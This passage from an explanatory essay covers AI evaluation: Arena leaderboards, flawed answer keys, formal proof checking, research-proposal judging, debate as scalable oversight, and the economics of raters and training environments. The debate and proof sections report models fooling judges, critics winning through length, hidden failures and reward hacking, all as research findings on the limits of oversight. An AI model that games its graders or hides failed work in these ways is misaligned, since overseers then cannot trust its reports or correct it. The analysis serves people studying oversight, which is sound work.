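Other tests separate these models clearly. R&D World reports that when ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, first appeared, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. Fable 5.2 has since scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, yet Arena's text voters put Opus 5.5 three points ahead.

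One explanation is that voters can't see the difference, since a weak argument is harder to spot than a broken web page or an unfinished job. Something similar happens in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that some of the models people preferred in blind clinical comparisons had substantial rates of safety failure, while several safer models ranked considerably lower. (The models didn't all face the same cases, so the study can't rank them precisely by safety.)

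The other explanation is that everyday chat doesn't need the extra ability. Both models can write a good birthday message, and a voter who calls it a tie is right. Suppose Fable 5.2 wins 80% of the time on prompts that need its extra ability and 50% of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate would stay below 51.4%, the upper end of the margin of error, as long as fewer than about one prompt in 20 needed that ability.

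Fixed benchmarks have reached a similar limit. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost identical headline scores. People found the differences by using the models for long tasks. This slightly favours the second explanation, because a program that checks answers doesn't overlook errors the way a casual voter does.

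The rankings alone can't show whether Arena's prompts are too easy or its voters can't tell which answer is better, because web development and agent work are both easier to inspect and more demanding than ordinary chat. A direct test would use questions with known answers that Fable 5.2 gets right and Opus 4.6 gets wrong. Arena would mainly need harder prompts if voters chose the right answers, and better-informed voters if they split evenly.

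### When the answer key is wrong

Difficult questions can also be too hard for the experts who write the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most contributors changed the conditions of a calculation they had recently published, so a solver had to find the original method, adapt it and work out a new result.

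The researchers gave the agents specific values to put into each formula and compared the resulting numbers with the experts'. They did this to avoid relying on an AI judge, which might not recognise that two formulas were equivalent.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the key. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every such case. No agent solved the remaining problem, whose solution, the researchers admit, involves some play on words.

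The experts could still judge the work, since they recognised their mistakes once a disagreement with a strong model made them look again. But if the model makes the same mistake as the expert, its wrong answer matches the key and gets full marks, and nobody investigates. Each agent also had only one attempt at each problem, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Wrong answer keys are common enough to limit what benchmarks can measure. Lambert says scores on most benchmarks top out at 90–95%, partly because of incorrect labels. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but scientists expect this artificial element to be solid and chemically reactive. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations in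 leading physics benchmarks.

A few wrong answers in an answer key lower every good model's assessment score by a similar amount, but they can do more harm in training. If 15 of 16 attempts give the right answer and one matches a mistaken key, GRPO strongly reinforces that wrong attempt. Even when the key is correct, *PHYRD* (2026) points out that numerical agreement doesn't establish that the argument behind an answer is valid.

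### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof checker avoids this last problem because it examines every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. Unless the checker has a bug, $d$ is effectively 100%, so a model gains nothing by hiding a failed step. Checkers can therefore confirm proofs that no person could have found. Chandra and colleagues list two recent results by AI agents that came with formal proofs: a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the "dying percolation conjecture".

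Proving the wrong statement remains a risk. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something easier to prove than what was intended. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion.

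A model that writes both the statement and the proof could exploit such mistakes, so someone else should write or check the statement. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, though it can require a good understanding of the definitions. The method also works only for questions that someone can state formally, and nobody has a formal definition of, for example, a worthwhile research project.

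### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research before anyone carries it out. Ten researchers gave scores out of five to 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

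Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) describes a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although its predecessor had just solved almost every physics problem in *TheoPhysEval*.

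Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all 19 models in the original test had been guessing, the best of them would have scored about 60% in roughly two out of five such tests. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount in a second version of the test, which suggests some real ability.

Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

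The comparison with people needs some care because the 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, on cases chosen for being clear, and the models had no such discussion. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Still, the models were tested on the same clear cases and mostly failed to identify which proposal the researchers preferred.

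*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a similar pattern in another set of scientific proposals. AI judges' rankings agreed with a human panel's less than individual reviewers' rankings did, even when the AI judges' average scores were close to the panel's. The AI judges matched people best on clarity and detail, and less well on novelty and feasibility.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, as Astra did at first in physics. The physicists could find out who was right by redoing their calculations, but someone would have to carry out two research proposals to find out which was better.

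### Research with measurable results

AI agents do much better when they can try an idea and measure the result. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, which researchers already had ways to measure. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

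These results are compatible with the poor scores on *TASTE*. An agent that can measure its results doesn't need to know in advance which idea is best, because it can test several and keep the one that works. But somebody has to decide what to measure. If a method lowers a model's score on a test for deception, the model may have become more honest, or just better at that test. People had noticed all ten of these failures before agents tried to fix them, and the hardest cases for safety are the failures nobody has noticed.

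### Debate between AIs

AISI uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't judge it efficiently. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one solution in 2018, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Each earns a reward for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A judge may be able to settle a dispute without understanding the whole subject. Suppose a model presents a calculation with 1,000 steps and its opponent says the result is wrong. The judge asks whether the two agree on the result after step 500. If they do, the mistake must be in the second half; otherwise, it must be in the first. After about ten such questions, only one disputed step remains, and the judge can check it.

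Debate works only if the opponent can tell where an argument goes wrong. A long argument may contain a flaw that neither side can find, even if the honest side has good reason to doubt the conclusion. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and they have designed more elaborate forms of debate to reduce it.

The best evidence that debate helps in training comes from Kenton and colleagues. In addition to the run in which the model fooled its judge, they trained a model to act as both a solver, which wrote solutions, and a critic, which wrote criticisms of them for the judge to read. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

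With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver kept its gains instead of losing them. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge worked alone and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so it was helping to train a more accurate model.

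The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

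Debate also needs a critic who knows more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with a format in which a model defends its own answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and the judges in those three accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the same three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

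Debate is a useful improvement but not a complete solution. Suppose a model completes 30% of its tasks and debate raises the share of bad work its judge notices from 50% to 60%. Hiding failures would still raise the model's apparent completion rate by 28 percentage points, down from 35. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single independent criticism may do as well as a full debate when nobody is training the debaters. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight contest. Debate did best, but all four became less reliable as the supervised model grew stronger.

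### Can a persuasive falsehood win?

The main objection to debate is that judges may reward the better debater instead of the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. They chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

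Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either claim, made no significant difference. Letting several people vote, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. These judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, which left fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that a debate could overturn. The result is still a warning for developers who want to automate the whole process.

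Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by having 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the tricks had the same effect on Carro and colleagues' participants and only the false side used them, the participants' accuracy would drop from 57.6% to 49%.

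That is close to a worst case, because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and only one side used them. If training taught both sides the same tricks, the effects might largely cancel out, unless the tricks worked better for falsehoods or the honest side could reply only with a long and tedious explanation.

Debate should therefore work best when one side can point to something the judge can check. The discussions among the researchers in *TASTE* suggest how often this happens in research. Misreading a proposal accounted for 17% of their disagreements, and an opponent can correct a misreading by quoting the text. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new situations, and the researchers would have had to run the experiments to settle those.

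## What each method costs and where it draws effort

Having skilled people check difficult work carefully is usually the most expensive way to get a score, because it takes them a long time. Experts in OpenAI's GDPval spent more than an hour on the average comparison, and Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* prices expert grading at $60–200 an hour. Short, simple comparisons are far cheaper. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost about $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with an AI judge.

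An AI judge costs more if it has to reason at length. GPT-6 Astra solved the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* for under $3 each on average, so a judge that reworked an equally hard problem from scratch might cost about the same.

With mechanical checks, developers pay once for a task and the program that grades it, and can then score any number of attempts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell such tasks. Several put the usual price at $200–2,000 per task. Environments for agents cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, though one environment may support hundreds of tasks.

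### What $100,000 buys

| Purchase | Price each | What $100,000 buys | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comparisons by crowd workers | $0.67 | 149,000 | 25 hours each for 100 people, at a minute per comparison |
| Short comparisons by an AI judge | $0.06 | 1.7 million | Hours, with many copies running at once |
| Thorough checks by an AI judge | Up to $3 | At least 33,000 | Hours to days |
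| Hour-long comparisons by experts | $60–200 | 500–1,670 | 5–17 hours each for 100 experts |
| Tasks with automated graders | $200–2,000 | 50–500 tasks | Probably weeks or months to build, then little time per attempt |

The prices for short comparisons are from 2023 and the times are estimates that leave out recruitment, so only the large differences matter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. That many verdicts would cost about $60 from a quick AI judge, $670 from crowd workers and $60,000–200,000 from experts. Arena doesn't pay its voters, but their votes take days to arrive. A developer who needs only an overall result can save money by correcting an AI judge with a small sample of human labels.

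Besides buying a task, developers pay for the computing to train on it, which Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task. If a developer spent $20,000 on a simple website copy and $80,000 on 400 tasks at $200 each, training on those tasks would cost another $960,000 at that rate.

The cheapest tasks may be poor value because a faulty grader can waste all the computing used on a task. With $2,400 of computing included, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The cheaper task is better value only if it works at least 59% as often as the more expensive one.

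### How far each purchase can be reused

A program can score a new attempt for very little, whereas a person has to read it. If a test costs $F$ to build and $c$ to run, and a human verdict costs $h$, the test becomes cheaper after

$$n=\frac{F}{h-c}$$

attempts. When $c$ is negligible, a $2,000 test beats a $100 expert verdict after 20 attempts. DeepSeek gave R1 16 attempts at each problem, so such a test would pay for itself the second time the model saw the problem. Against a $0.67 verdict, it would take about 3,000 attempts.

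In training, a reward model also lets developers reuse ratings, but buying more ratings soon brings little benefit. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million at $0.67 each would cost $1.8 million and, under Aouad and colleagues' formula, yield 9% more improvement.

In assessment, people have to judge every new model's answers. Having one expert spend an hour on each of GDPval's 220 comparisons would cost about $13,000–44,000 per model. Arena's old votes remain useful for assessing a new model because they help to establish its opponents' ratings.

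Training tasks also become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time. Several wanted a model to pass at least 2–3% of the time at the start. At a 2% pass rate, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including a success, and 128 attempts have a 92% chance. Training on very hard tasks therefore takes a lot of computing before the model learns anything from them.

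### From general raters to experts and environments

In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who helped train its Grok models, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cites Business Insider. They were about a third of a 1,500-person team, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. xAI told staff that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". At the same time, it announced that it would expand its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance tenfold. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes both messages.

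The expansion may not have gone as planned. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI had paused hiring these specialists by June 2026. One company's staffing decisions are also weak evidence about the industry.

Mercor's revenue is better evidence that developers are paying for expertise. The company recruits people such as lawyers, doctors and engineers to help train and assess models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from AI model developers. The Information saw these figures in a financial document, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced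 $750 million of new funding at a $20 billion valuation (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Automated scoring hasn't removed the need to pay people. Many now write the standards that programs and AI judges apply, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench. Mercor's total doesn't separate this work from ordinary ratings, so it can't show how much spending has shifted from ratings to writing standards.

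Companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, including Mercor and Surge AI, now sell environments as well. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, another startup in this market, reached a valuation of $750 million.

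How much developers spend on environments is unclear. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and that this would likely grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $99 million would bring the total to less than $500 million. However, the $1 billion figure was a plan under discussion, and Wing VC's estimate may cover only some kinds of environment.

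Either amount would be small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Developers therefore have good reason to pay more for reliable tasks if that makes their computing more productive. Some are also building more environments themselves, which avoids suppliers' margins and keeps their training priorities secret.

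### Raters' pay and conditions

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. Foody describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". $410 million split equally among five million people would be about $82 each for six months. Even if the network was half that size at the time, the average would be $164, so most members probably do little or no paid work.

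The contractors' share of revenue may also fall. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors remain the main direct cost, they would receive less than half of revenue. Their hourly pay wouldn't necessarily fall, because Mercor could earn more from products that need fewer hours of human work.

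Some of the lowest documented pay was for earlier work on harmful content. The Time magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a system to detect such text. Under its contract, OpenAI paid their employer $12.50 an hour. These workers weren't judging chatbot answers, so their pay isn't directly comparable with that of Mercor's experts, but a model's training can depend on both kinds of work.

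The work can also end suddenly. xAI's laid-off workers lost access to company systems immediately, although xAI said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. Arena doesn't employ its voters, who get free use of leading models instead of wages.

### Arena's customers are the companies it ranks

Arena began as a student project and is now a large business. It launched its first paid service in September 2025 and reached $30 million in annualised revenue that December. By June 2026 the figure was $100 million, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. Its valuation was $1.7 billion in January, nearly triple the May 2025 figure (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*), and reached $3.1 billion in October.

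Arena, then called LMArena, said in January that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI and earned its revenue from AI developers and other businesses. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, another company that assesses models, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July, mainly through contracts with leading AI developers.

These companies have a conflict of interest because their customers want to rank highly. Arena says selling a high rank would destroy its business, because customers pay for a ranking they can trust. According to an account of an interview with its chief executive in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), even a nine-figure payment for first place wouldn't be worth taking.

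Arena also has rules that make favouritism harder. It publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculations. Once it starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena releases the score when the test is complete.

This is a good answer to the fear that Arena might sell first place, but a weaker answer to concerns about Arena's less visible decisions. Arena decides how many unreleased variants a developer may test and which conversations it shares with developers. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model before Arena publishes anything. According to Sacra, Arena's revenue grows with the number of battles, votes and prompts that customers use. If that usage includes tests of private variants, Arena has a financial reason to oppose a strict limit on them, even if it reports its scores honestly.

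Arena's income may also be less secure than it looks from the headline figure. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledges the revenue isn't recurring. Customers pay for what they use, so a large developer could reduce its spending without cancelling a subscription. This gives Arena more reason to keep a few important customers happy.

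### Work aimed at raters

Developers who rely on ratings have a reason to work on whatever raters notice. That may be clearer explanations, but also more attractive formatting, a more flattering tone or a chatbot that keeps people talking. Users' immediate reactions can enter training directly, as they did when OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o update.

Meta's Llama 4, with its private variants on Arena, is the clearest documented case of work aimed at a leaderboard. Any work on tuning the Arena version to voters' taste was of little direct use to people who downloaded the standard one. (Some of it may still have taught Meta how to improve later models.)

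### Work aimed at tests

Automated scores can draw developers towards tasks that are easy to check. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks with the tasks people do in 923 occupations. Mercor counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
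| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| All occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% |

The high figure for computing fits the idea that developers favour checkable work, but the legal figure fits it less well, because few programs can tell whether legal advice is good. Commercial value probably matters too, since software and legal work are both expensive. The map includes only public agent tests that models haven't yet mastered, so it may leave out tests of medical conversation such as HealthBench. Mercor sells assessments, so it has a reason to draw attention to gaps.

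Automated graders also need a lot of maintenance. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". When a model always fails a task, someone may also have to solve it without seeing the answer to confirm that it can be solved. Interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't using AI to do it.

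A faulty benchmark can create a lot of work. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviews of each. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems because of unfair tests, unclear instructions or other faults, and built the 500-problem Verified version from those that remained.

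In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the Verified version. It had examined 138 problems that o3 often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Any developer that worked to gain the last few points was therefore partly working to satisfy faulty tests. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

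### Wasted effort or ordinary progress

These cases show that developers spend money and time on scores, but they don't show what the developers would otherwise have done. Meta's private variants, xAI's layoffs, Mercor's revenue and the faults in SWE-bench are all documented. The claim that developers neglect better work is mostly an inference. One seller of environments told Barber and Denain that AI developers focus heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". That is an informed opinion, but the seller is a supplier and said that developers focus on value as well as ease of measurement.

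Commentators also disagree about what a high rank on Arena means. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Willison asked whether a successful developer had mainly gamed the ranking, or had made models that were good everywhere and then adjusted them to voters' taste. The researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested also looking at which models people choose on OpenRouter, a service that lets businesses switch easily between developers' models. Customers there choose models for real work, though price and habit may also influence them.

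The opposing view is that engineers normally improve a product by trying to raise its score. Arena argues that companies always test many versions before a release, and that testing them on its site gives the public a say in which ones go forward. Scores have also risen alongside useful abilities. Cognition's SWE-2 improved as much on Terminal-Bench 4 as on the company's own coding benchmark, and the best result on the human-judged Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Such gains would be very hard to explain if developers had only been learning to exploit tests.

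Developers also seem to move on from checkable tasks that stop being useful. Mathematics was one of the first subjects used for training on verifiable rewards, and its problems are still easy to produce and check. Yet one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for them might be shrinking, and another said skills learned from them don't transfer as well to other work. Demand is growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which need more elaborate environments but are closer to what businesses will pay for.
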